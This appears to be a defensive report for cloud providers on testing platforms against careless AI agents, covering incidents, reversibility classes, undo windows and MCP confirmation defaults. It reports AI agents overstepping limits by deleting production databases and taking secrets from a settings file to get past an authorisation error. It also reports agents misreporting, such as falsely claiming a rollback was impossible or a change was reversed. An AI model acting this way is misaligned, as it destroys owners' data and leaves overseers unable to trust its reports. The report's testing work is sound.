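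The total of 188 is best treated as approximate. The post's three main categories add up to 218, and it doesn't explain the difference. It lists three separate incidents of agents stuck in loops that each ran up a $47,000 bill, which could be one story told three times. It also says PocketOS permanently lost some data, although the company's founder had announced a month before the post that Railway had recovered it. The examples are still useful as leads, but an evaluator should look up the original report before building a test on one.

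The AI Incident Database collects harms from every kind of AI, and its numbering had passed 1,600 by the summer of 2026. Its entry on a database lost in July, *Incident 1676* (2026), has an editor's summary, a list of the products and people involved, and links to a Reddit post by the developer and two write-ups. The site also suggests similar incidents by comparing their wording, but its suggestions for this entry are a copyright dispute and two car crashes. An evaluator looking for other databases lost in the same way will therefore have to search by product and command.

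### Four losses and what would have limited them

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live data. According to SaaStr's account, he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent responded to empty results from a database query by running destructive commands. They reached live business data because the app's development and public versions shared a database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

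The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in posts reproduced by The Stack that the platform could restore a whole project with one click.

Separate databases for development and production would have prevented the loss, since the same commands would have emptied a test database instead. Masad announced that change within days, according to Tom's Hardware, and the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation. Lemkin's freeze on changes was only an instruction in a conversation. A platform setting that made the database read-only would have enforced the freeze even if the agent ignored him.

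In *Incident 1676*, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the schema, or table structure, of a personal project's database on 28 July 2026. The database was hosted on Supabase, and the agent used Prisma, a toolkit for changing schemas. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that only compares two versions of a schema. To make the comparison, Prisma may need a shadow database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes as a second, temporary database. Prisma wipes it and rebuilds it from the project's migrations, the files that record past schema changes. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the production database.

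Antipov (2026) adds in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the reset hit all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migration files didn't mention them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source toolkit, acknowledges that accidents like this are "tool failures", though Madden was also promoting a new version without a shadow database. Prisma could have prevented this loss by refusing to wipe a database that already held data. Supabase could not tell from the SQL commands that they were a mistake, but a host like it can limit the damage by offering credentials that can't drop tables and a way to restore the data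 to a minute before the command.

The same mistake appears in three posts on Railway's forum that show no sign of an agent. *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) reports the loss in May of about nine months of records. *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim, 2026) reports 37 tables found empty in July, and *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) reports the loss of a live business's database that summer. Railway declined to restore the data each time because the users had caused the loss and had no backups of their own. Its undo window did not help because Prisma had erased the data without deleting the volume.

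Runaway loops need a different protection, because an undo button can't recover money already spent on computing. In one of the $47,000 cases that Halamish and Tokarev list, a program that added details to data records made 2.3 million API calls in a weekend. That is about 13 calls a second for 48 hours, at roughly two cents each. No single call would have looked wrong, but if the calls were evenly spread, a $500 spending limit would have stopped the loop after about half an hour.

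In October 2026, a finished season of the Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge* disappeared weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources, who said an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". The backup system also failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. A regular trial restoration would probably have exposed the faulty backup while the season still existed. A platform test should therefore restore some data from a backup, not just confirm that the backup is listed.

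### Two losses before agents

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was looking into a problem with the billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to Amazon's public summary, the engineer ran a routine command to take a few servers offline but entered one of its inputs incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that S3 needed to find stored files, disrupting S3's Northern Virginia region for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take any part of the system below its minimum capacity.

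In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud, a dedicated group of servers, belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google later explained that UniSuper's account and its other projects were unaffected, though news stories often said the account had been deleted. Google's staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up the private cloud a year earlier, so the tool gave it a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning. UniSuper rebuilt its systems from surviving backups, and members could not use their online accounts for about a week.

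These losses resemble the recent ones. At Amazon, Google and Prisma, one wrong or missing value turned a routine operation into a destructive one, and the tool didn't check whether the result was plausible. Google's warning covered only one route to deletion, and so did Railway's undo window before the PocketOS accident. These weaknesses are older than AI agents, and Amazon's minimum-capacity rule would stop an agent as well as an engineer.

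Agents probably trigger some weaknesses more often than people do, though, such as credentials left within reach. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to debug an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them in a web request, much as the PocketOS agent did. An engineer could do the same but would more likely ask a colleague for access. Agents can also switch between test and production systems many times in an hour, and keep repeating a failing step overnight with nobody watching. These are reasons to expect more accidents of certain kinds, but nobody has compared how often agents and people make these mistakes on the same platform.

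### A profile of the careless client

The incidents suggest six behaviours that a platform should withstand. A tester can script each one instead of waiting for a model to make the mistake.

| Behaviour | What the test client does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment | Sends a command meant for test data to production | Replit's agent changed live data while developing an app |
| Over-broad credential | Uses any credential that works, whatever its purpose | An agent took secrets from a settings file to get past an authorisation error |
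| Guessed parameter | Fills in a required value without checking it | Claude Opus 5 gave a production address for the shadow database |
| Blind retry | Repeats a call without checking whether it already worked | A coding agent's retries cost $4,200 in three hours |
| False report of success | Tells the owner that all is well when it isn't | An agent said it had reversed a settings change that was still in place |
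| Runaway loop | Keeps sending valid calls without a limit | A program made 2.3 million calls in a weekend |

The evidence for blind retries comes more from experiments than from incidents. The $4,200 case from Halamish and Tokarev involved wasted money but no duplicate payment or order. Duplicates did occur in AFT-Bench. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional program resends the same request, while an agent's model writes the request again and may change it. If the new request contains a new idempotency key, the platform will treat it as a new order. A test should therefore include one retry with the original key and another with a new one.

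An agent's false report matters when testing the platform as well as the model, because it affects how long an undo window needs to be. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening and reports that everything went well, the owner may not look until Monday, after a 48-hour window has closed. The test client should not report the deletion, so that the tester can see whether the platform itself alerts the owner.

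The client should also ignore warnings unless they block its call. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the mistaken belief behind the failure appeared before the failure itself. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and most tasks involved answering questions, not managing infrastructure, so the exact figures may not hold for infrastructure work. But they make it risky to assume that an agent will read a warning and stop.

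Real agents don't usually show all six behaviours at once. Claude Opus 5, for instance, promptly told the developer that it had destroyed the database. It makes sense to test the behaviours separately, so that a failure can be traced to a particular weakness, and then to combine those that make each other worse, such as a deletion in the wrong environment followed by a false report.

### What the record cannot show

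A provider can't learn from any of the three collections how often agents cause harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found unauthorised deletion or overwriting in about a quarter of their confirmed failures, but they don't know how many sessions went well. Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65% of the failures, which may partly reflect how often developers use agents for those tasks. The trend is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and the subject was attracting more attention.

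Many accidents never become public. The security vendor Zenity commissioned a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 47% of respondents said they had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar finding from the research firm EMA. If these figures are roughly right, the public cases are a small fraction of the total. But an agent can exceed its scope without doing any damage, so the surveys don't show how many serious losses are missing from the public record. Companies may be especially reluctant to report a leaked password or an improper permission that they fixed quietly.

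The causes are often uncertain too. The account of the Supabase loss rests on one developer's Reddit post, and later write-ups don't add independent evidence. One dates the loss to early August, although Antipov had reported it on 30 July. Victims may leave out an instruction they regret giving, and they rarely have access to the provider's logs.

For these reasons, an evaluator should start with severe losses that a customer couldn't reverse, rather than rank tests by how often each kind of accident appears in the record. Uncertainty about the cause matters less, because a tester can reproduce the call and see what the platform does. Whether a person or an agent deleted the Swedish television series, the same test would show whether the backup worked.

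### From an incident to a test

The Supabase and Prisma loss makes a good test case because the command is known and several people have made the same mistake. A database hosting company could write the test as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A throwaway project with a "production" database of 22 tables and a known set of rows. The migration files lack two of the tables. The project has the backup settings a new customer gets by default, and the production address is in its settings file. |
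| Task | Report the differences between the migration files and the live database. Nothing needs deleting. |
| Obstacle | Prisma requires a shadow database, but nobody has set one up. |
| Client's action | Run `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database, then report success. |
| Pass condition | Either all the data is still there, or the owner can restore every table and row within an hour, using only the controls available to an ordinary customer. |

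The one-hour limit is a matter of judgement, and a payment company might need a shorter one. The pass condition depends on the data, not on error messages, because a platform could display a warning and still delete everything. The condition also rules out help from support staff, which Railway gave PocketOS but refused the three customers who made the Prisma mistake.

The tester should use a version of Prisma that still has a shadow database, and repeat the test by sending the same deletion commands directly to the host. Otherwise, a new safety check in Prisma could make the host appear safe when its own protections haven't changed. As a control, the tester should also run the Prisma command with an empty database in the shadow field and require it to succeed, so that a platform can't pass by blocking useful work.

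Based on the three forum threads, Railway's databases would have failed this test in the summer of 2026 unless the customer had turned on backups. Railway might reasonably object that it describes its databases as unmanaged and offers backups on its paid plans. The tester can allow for this by reporting two results for each plan, one with the default settings and one with every available protection turned on. If only the default fails, the provider can fix the problem by changing a setting for new customers. If both fail, the customer can be safe on that platform only by keeping a copy of the data somewhere else.

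## Checking permissions and undo for destructive operations

The Prisma test covers one way to cause one kind of loss. A large platform accepts hundreds of calls, and nobody has yet published an accident report about most of the dangerous ones. A provider can find those by going through its operations one at a time and recording what each call can destroy, whether the owner can get it back, and which credentials allow the call. Most of this work needs only the documentation and a throwaway account.

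### Listing every operation

Most of the list of destructive operations comes from the API's published schema, and the rest comes from the command-line program's help text, the MCP server's tools and the dashboard's buttons. An operation gets a separate row for each route that offers it, because the same deletion may be reversible through one route and permanent through another, as it was at Railway. Commands that act directly on the data, such as SQL sent over a database connection, also need rows.

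The auditor then records who, if anyone, can undo the operation and for how long. The agent that made a mistake is often the wrong one to repair it, so an undo that works only through that agent may be of little use. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, didn't notice, and destroyed the files one by one by moving them there. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

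The next column is for whatever else the call deletes. On Azure, deleting a resource group, which is a container for related resources, deletes everything in it. DV (2025), in *Accidentally Deleted Resource Group*, asked Microsoft's forum how to recover a database server and a small database lost this way ten days earlier, and learned that it would take a support request. The auditor therefore has to trace each container down to the data inside it. Deleting a container can also bypass protections on its contents. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* lists project deletion among the things that a database's deletion lock doesn't stop.

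The last column is for the narrowest credential that permits the call. The auditor can find it by starting with a token that allows nothing and adding permissions one at a time until the call succeeds. It is just as useful to find the most destructive call that a token for a harmless job can make. At Railway, this check would have exposed the weakness behind the PocketOS accident.

### Five classes of reversibility

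"Reversible" can mean anything from pressing a button to asking support staff for help, so an audit needs a scale. In November, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposed a scale that sorts AI agents' actions into five classes. The examples below are illustrative.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | List the databases |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Change a private setting after saving the old value |
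| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Create a server by mistake, then delete it and pay for the hour |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Revoke a colleague's login |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can reverse the result or make up for it | Send customer records to a stranger |

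R1 requires a full record of the earlier state, and whoever is responsible for the call must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log with every detail of a deleted database's settings might not let anyone restore the database.

The class also depends on the arguments the client passes, so one operation may need several ratings. If the auditor doesn't recognise a call, it goes in R4 until someone shows that it belongs in another class, and a harmless-sounding name isn't enough to show that. For instance, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that makes changes.

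Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, the rating for irreversible actions. If other platforms are similar, an auditor can deal with more than half of the tools quickly, but over half of the rest will be rated R4.

The hints that an MCP server can attach to its tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", don't replace the rating. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and the converted hint differed from their rating for 118. But their ratings are questionable too. They drafted them with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were higher. The scale is useful mainly because the auditor has to write down a claim that a test can disprove. To test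 it, the auditor still has to delete something, follow the documented recovery steps and compare the result with the original.

### One deletion, classed in full

In Amazon's managed database service, RDS, the class can vary greatly within a single operation. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* describes a call that deletes a database and can't be canceled or reversed once it has begun. Recovery therefore means building a new database from whatever copies survive.

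By default, AWS takes a final snapshot before deleting a database, and the caller has to name the snapshot. The caller can skip this step by setting `SkipFinalSnapshot`. AWS also deletes the automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. Manual snapshots survive, and so do automated backups copied to another region. A read replica (a continuously updated copy) in the same region becomes an independent database.

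| Version of the call | What the owner can restore | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Final snapshot taken | The data as it was just before the deletion | R3 if the database was in use, R2 if it was idle |
| Snapshot skipped, automated backups kept | Any moment the backups cover, until they expire | The same, then R4 after the last backup expires |
| Snapshot skipped, automated backups deleted | Only an older snapshot, a replica or a copy in another region | R4 if none exists |

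Deleting a live database gets R3 even with a perfect snapshot, because its users are cut off until somebody builds the replacement. In the worst case, recovery may depend on AWS support. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, since recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. One could argue that this justifies R3 for the worst case too, but an audit shouldn't credit a provider for a recovery it doesn't promise.

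The sample request in AWS's documentation sets `SkipFinalSnapshot=true` and leaves the automated backups at their default, which is the worst combination of settings. An agent that copies this example, as agents often do, would delete the database and its automated backups without a final snapshot. AWS could fix the example by changing one line.

An AWS policy can give an agent permission to delete only one named database. Turning off that database's deletion lock requires a separate permission to modify it, so an agent with only the delete permission can't delete the database while it's locked. An agent with full administrator access can turn off the lock and then delete the database.

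### Building undo into the call

An auditor who works all this out by hand has to do it again whenever the API changes. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, suggested that the API could supply the information itself. NaSh is a design for a shell (the program in which users type commands to a computer) that takes instructions in ordinary language and lets users reverse an AI model's mistakes. Changes to local files are easy to reverse, because the shell can save the old version of each file first. Calls to outside services are harder to reverse, because only the service can do it.

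Under this proposal, a provider's developers would write an "undo" routine for each operation that can be undone. Every reply would include an undo context, which specifies how the client can start the undo and what limits apply, such as a deadline. When one service calls others, it would combine their undo contexts with its own limits and return the result to its caller.

Suppose a call to close a customer's account deletes a database recoverable for 48 hours, files recoverable for seven days, and a domain name recoverable from the registrar for one day. The combined undo context would give a deadline of one day, because after that the account can't be fully restored. If one of the services offered no undo, the combined context would have to show that too, since a deadline alone would be misleading.

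Gyawali and colleagues didn't build or test this part of the design. A careless client might ignore the undo context, but the software around the agent could still save it and show it to the owner. With such a record, PocketOS's staff would have known whether anything was left to restore. The record would also make an audit easier to automate, because the tester could follow each undo context and see whether it works.

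### What providers turn on by default

Most large providers offer several protections, but usually only the ones that are on by default will protect a careless client. On both AWS and Google Cloud, the default for deletion locks depends on how the customer creates the database. AWS turns the lock on for databases created in its dashboard, but AWS's *deletionProtection* lists the API default as off. Google's Cloud SQL turns it on in the dashboard and in Terraform, a popular tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and otherwise leaves it off. This is probably because scripts often create temporary databases and have to delete them afterwards. As a result, databases that agents create through the API are the least likely to have a lock.

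Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* describes a final backup, normally kept for 30 days, and an option to keep existing backups after deletion, but customers must opt in to each. Google Cloud says its file storage has a default seven-day soft delete because accidental deletions are "all too common".

Microsoft's *Restore-AzSqlServer* describes a feature for recovering deleted database servers. The feature is still in public preview, a trial stage before full release, and Microsoft turned it on for servers more than two years old but not for newer ones. Microsoft's Azure Backup service keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default. Instaclustr, a smaller host that runs open-source databases for its customers, keeps backups for seven days after a customer deletes a cluster.

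| Provider and service | Protection | Default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, RDS databases | Deletion lock | On from the dashboard, off from the API |
| AWS, RDS databases | Final snapshot | On, but the caller can skip it |
| AWS, RDS databases | Automated backups kept after deletion | Off |
| Google Cloud, SQL databases | Deletion lock | On from the dashboard or Terraform, otherwise off |
| Google Cloud, SQL databases | Final backup, 30 days | Off |
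| Google Cloud, file storage | Soft delete, 7 days | On |
| Azure, SQL servers | Soft delete, up to 7 days | Off for servers under two years old |
| Azure, backup service | Soft delete, 14 days | On |
| Instaclustr, database clusters | Backups kept for 7 days | On |
| Railway, deleted volumes | Soft delete, 48 hours | On |

The customer's own tools can change these defaults. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer notes that Terraform deletes a database's automated backups when it deletes the database, unless someone changes the setting, and proposes a safer default for GitLab's own systems. A provider should therefore test its platform through popular tools as well as directly.

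A protection can also be on and fail to prevent an accident. Microsoft notes that a read-only lock on an Azure database server stops a client from deleting the server but doesn't stop it from deleting the data inside. Google's database lock doesn't stop anyone from deleting a backup, and a client with Google's editor role can turn the lock off. Azure offers one lock that is much harder to remove. According to Microsoft, since February 2026 a customer who makes long-term backups immutable can't delete the server until those backups are gone. That would stop almost any careless client from deleting the server, but it would also block a customer who has changed their mind and wants to delete it.

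Even a successful recovery may be incomplete. When a customer restores a deleted Azure SQL server, its firewall rules, private network connections and encryption keys don't come back, and the customer has to restore the databases separately. An auditor who checks only for the message "server restored" would rate the recovery too highly.

### Protections that customers must set up

Staged changes split a destructive operation into a proposal and a later step that carries it out. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, falcor84 described building APIs that link the two steps with a one-time code. If the resources change before the client sends the code back, the client has to start again. Others in the discussion objected that an agent would simply send the code. They are probably right, so staging shouldn't count as an undo, but it does protect against acting on outdated information and gives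 a person or another program a definite proposal to check.

Putting staging and production in different accounts offers little protection if the agent can find a token for both. Backups are also safer when kept separate from the original data. Google Cloud's standard database backups sit in the same project as the database, while its "enhanced" option stores them in a central backup project, which protects them better if someone deletes the database's project.

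Short-lived tokens address the problem of forgotten credentials. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired an hour after its creation, the agent's call would have failed. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) combines short lifetimes with a narrow scope. The agent can't call the cloud directly, so it submits a proposal to a separate program, which checks it against the current state of the system. If the program approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that allow only the approved action on the named resource.

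In one simulation by He and Yu, an agent proposed to shut down a server it thought was unused, and the program blocked this because other services depended on the server. The researchers report that the system blocked every unsafe change they simulated, but they built both the system and the scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about real platforms. A token with narrow permissions mainly keeps one mistake from spreading to other resources, and doesn't help if the program approves the wrong deletion.

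AWS supports such credentials, but customers have to set up their agents to use them. Agents in typical cloud environments run on long-lived accounts with broad permissions, according to He and Yu. Google Cloud is more restrictive about database deletion. By default, only high-level roles such as Cloud SQL Admin can delete a database, according to Google Cloud's *Delete instances*. Railway's ordinary tokens still can't be limited to particular operations.

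### How long should the undo window be?

The right length for an undo window depends on how quickly owners notice a mistaken deletion. Suppose a platform's customers delete 20 databases by mistake each year and have no other copies. If they notice 90% of the deletions within 48 hours and every restoration works, a 48-hour window saves 18 of the 20.

If owners notice a share d of N mistaken deletions before the undo window closes, the number lost is N × (1 − d). A small increase in d can therefore prevent a large share of the losses. With 20 mistaken deletions, raising d from 90% to 95%, perhaps by emailing the owner after each deletion, would cut the losses from two to one. If d were only 60%, because agents often reported that all was well, customers would lose eight.

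To estimate how many deletions a 48-hour window would miss because of weekends, suppose agents work around the clock and make mistakes evenly through the week, while owners check their systems only at 9 a.m. each weekday. Anything deleted between 9 a.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday would go unnoticed for more than 48 hours. That is one day in seven, so about three of the 20 databases would be lost. A 72-hour window would save all of them.

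Longer windows cost more because the platform can't distinguish mistakes from intended deletions, so it has to keep every deleted database. Suppose customers delete 1,000 databases a year, including the 20 deleted by mistake, and each holds 100 gigabytes, stored at 10 cents per gigabyte per month. In the following table, the shares of mistakes noticed are invented, except for the 90% assumed above.

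| Window | Noticed in time | Lost per year | Storage cost per year | Cost of each extra database saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | $0 | |
| 1 day | 70% | 6 | $333 | $24 |
| 2 days | 90% | 2 | $667 | $83 |
| 7 days | 97% | 0.6 | $2,333 | $1,190 |
| 30 days | 99% | 0.2 | $10,000 | $19,167 |

If losing a database costs a customer $10,000, extending the window from two days to seven is clearly worthwhile, but extending it to 30 isn't. If the loss would cost $100,000, extending it to 30 days is well worth the cost. A provider could offer seven days to everyone and let customers with more valuable data pay for longer.

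A provider can replace the invented figures with its own by measuring how long customers take to ask for deleted data. Public posts give only a rough idea of this delay. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, xingl724 was two days too late, and DV would have missed a seven-day window by three days. People who notice a deletion in time can usually restore the data themselves and have no reason to post, so these cases make owners seem slower to respond than they are.

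### Storage bills and the duty to erase

Customers are more likely to keep a recovery window if they don't have to pay for it. Google charges for soft-deleted files as if they were still live. Instaclustr turned off Google's soft delete because it already kept backups for seven days, and its customers would have had to pay for another seven. Microsoft doesn't charge to keep deleted backups for the default 14 days, which removes one reason to turn the protection off. Soft delete raises costs most for temporary data, and Google suggests keeping files that programs constantly create and delete in storage without it.

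Privacy law can also limit how long deleted data stays recoverable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires a company to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" after a valid request, and to tell the person what it has done within a month, with extensions for difficult cases. A recovery window of two or seven days should usually comply, but the 90 days Google allows for files could be hard to justify. A commenter on Hacker News complained that companies already hide data when customers want it erased.

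Services differ in whether and how they let customers permanently erase deleted data before the retention window ends. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* describes a database service that lets an authorised user purge the data early. To erase a deleted Azure SQL server early, the customer has to restore it, set the window to zero and delete it again. Google's file storage doesn't allow permanent deletion during the window. This gives the best protection against a careless agent but the least flexibility for a company with an erasure request.

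Purging deleted files early and shortening the recovery window are also destructive operations, and each needs its own row in the audit. On Google's file storage, a shorter window applies only to later deletions, so an agent can't use it to erase files it has already deleted. But the agent could set the window to zero and then permanently delete the remaining files, so the permission to change the window should be separate from the permission to delete files.

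### What undo cannot reach

Some harm can't be reversed, however long the undo window is. Vanlightly points out that once the wrong person has read an email, nobody can make them unread it. The same goes for leaked data. A provider can delete the message or close the public link, but Waghmare and Sufi still classify intended delivery to an outsider as R4, because the recipient may have kept a copy. For these operations, the platform has to act before the data leaves, for instance by holding outgoing messages briefly or limiting who can receive them.

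Even a full refund may not undo all the harm from a payment, because the customer might already have missed a bill while the money was gone. Gyawali and colleagues expect that some cloud APIs will let a client undo an action but not the charge for it. For example, an agent that rents 100 servers by mistake can shut them down, but the customer still owes for the time they ran. Such an operation belongs in R2 only if a spending limit or similar control bounds the cost.

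Undoing a mistaken change can destroy work that people have since built on it, which is the easiest problem to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi had a test client edit a file, then made a legitimate edit and restored the original file. This erased the legitimate edit every time. A method that merged the changes preserved the legitimate edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line. In a similar database test, the client created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but destroyed the new row.

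A tester who only compares the data before the mistake with the data after the undo would pass that recovery. The test should therefore include a legitimate change between the mistake and the undo, and check that it survives. Google's file storage partly solves this problem. If someone has uploaded a new file under the same name as a deleted one, restoring the old file replaces the new one, but the new one is only soft-deleted, so the owner can still recover it.

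## Checking whether a person is asked before a destructive call

If an agent pays the wrong supplier or emails the wrong person, an undo window comes too late. The main safeguard left is to ask someone first, so the auditor needs to check whether anyone gets the chance to refuse. The application running the agent, such as a coding tool or a chat program, can show the user each call before sending it. The server that receives the call can also hold it until someone answers.

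The application and the server each have a reason to leave it to the other to ask the user. The application often can't tell what a call will do, because someone else wrote the tool. The server has no screen and can't see whether the application has already asked, so if it asks too, the user may be asked twice. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS. Their server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls ...". Many client applications don't, and when the server doesn't ask either, the agent decides alone whether to make the call.

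### Labels and questions in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, states that there "SHOULD always" be a person who can deny a tool call. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an application that never asks anyone still complies.

MCP gives servers two ways to help. The first is to label a tool with annotations that describe its behavior to the application. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves everything unchanged, and `destructiveHint` indicates whether its changes may delete or overwrite something rather than only add to it. If the developer leaves both out, the application should assume that the tool can make destructive changes. But these labels are only hints and "aren't enforcement" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server could label a tool read-only and still delete files.

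The second way is elicitation, in which the server answers the agent's call with a request for input from the user. The application shows the question to the user, who can accept, decline or close it. The application then sends the call again with the user's response. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also describes a version in which the user opens a web page, so that the answer goes to the server without passing through the application. The server can use a version only if the application has declared support for it. If the application supports neither, the server must either go ahead or refuse, and according to Yao and colleagues the specification doesn't settle which.

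### A survey of both sides

Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 others at random. A program picked out tools that looked destructive. Two language models then read the code of 366 of these and classified what each server does by default before running the tool, with a third model settling disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 destructive. Two people checked 60 classifications and agreed with 58. Because the program had missed many destructive tools, the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and adjusted their estimates.

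| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if it can, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%) therefore have no server-side confirmation. Anyone can publish to the registry, so the figure may not hold for servers run by large cloud providers. But among the destructive tools the program picked out, those in the most popular repositories were more likely to have neither a confirmation nor a label (43%, compared with 34% in the rest).

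Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 25 open-source applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step, including all 16 toolkits. Seven ask the user before ordinary calls, one uses the annotations to decide whether to ask, and one lets a language model decide. Most of the toolkits let developers add an approval step, but developers have to know they need one.

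The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing requires a person's approval. One database server, for example, has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user first, through elicitation, but goes ahead if the application can't pass on the question. The coding application Cline doesn't pass on such questions or ask any of its own, so the deletion would run there without anyone seeing it first.

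The 60.7% figure counts an obscure application as much as a popular one, so it doesn't measure the share of users or calls. It also depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. The finding that servers contribute very little seems more robust. They ask the user in only about 3% of the pairs, so whether anyone sees a destructive call depends almost entirely on the customer's choice of application.

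### Which side should change?

Yao and colleagues calculated how different defaults would change the share of unapproved pairs. If every application passed servers' questions on to the user, the share would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because most destructive tools never trigger one. If every application asked the user unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are mislabeled as safe.

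Asking by default means many more prompts. Some tools looked destructive to the program but were harmless. The share of application pairs in which the user has to approve one of these tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. If an agent made 100 calls to such tools in a session, spread evenly over the pairs, the user would see about 83 prompts instead of 33. The burden could be heavier, because unlabelled tools that only read data would also cause prompts, and agents usually read far more than they delete.

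A provider can reduce this burden by labelling its read-only tools correctly, which takes about one line of code per tool. It could also make its own server refuse any destructive call that a person hasn't approved. But if every server did this through elicitation, 71.0% of the application pairs would end in a refusal, because most applications can't relay the server's question to the user. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the application, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting applications declare that they obtain approval, though a server would have to rely on the declaration being true.

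### Do people read the prompts?

More prompts help only if people read them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work and, partway through, saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and a user in the example above would see 83.

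The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But other evidence supports the finding. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

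Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision.

A person shown only the PocketOS agent's command could not have told from it that the volume was a production volume. Railway could have looked that up and included it in the confirmation prompt.

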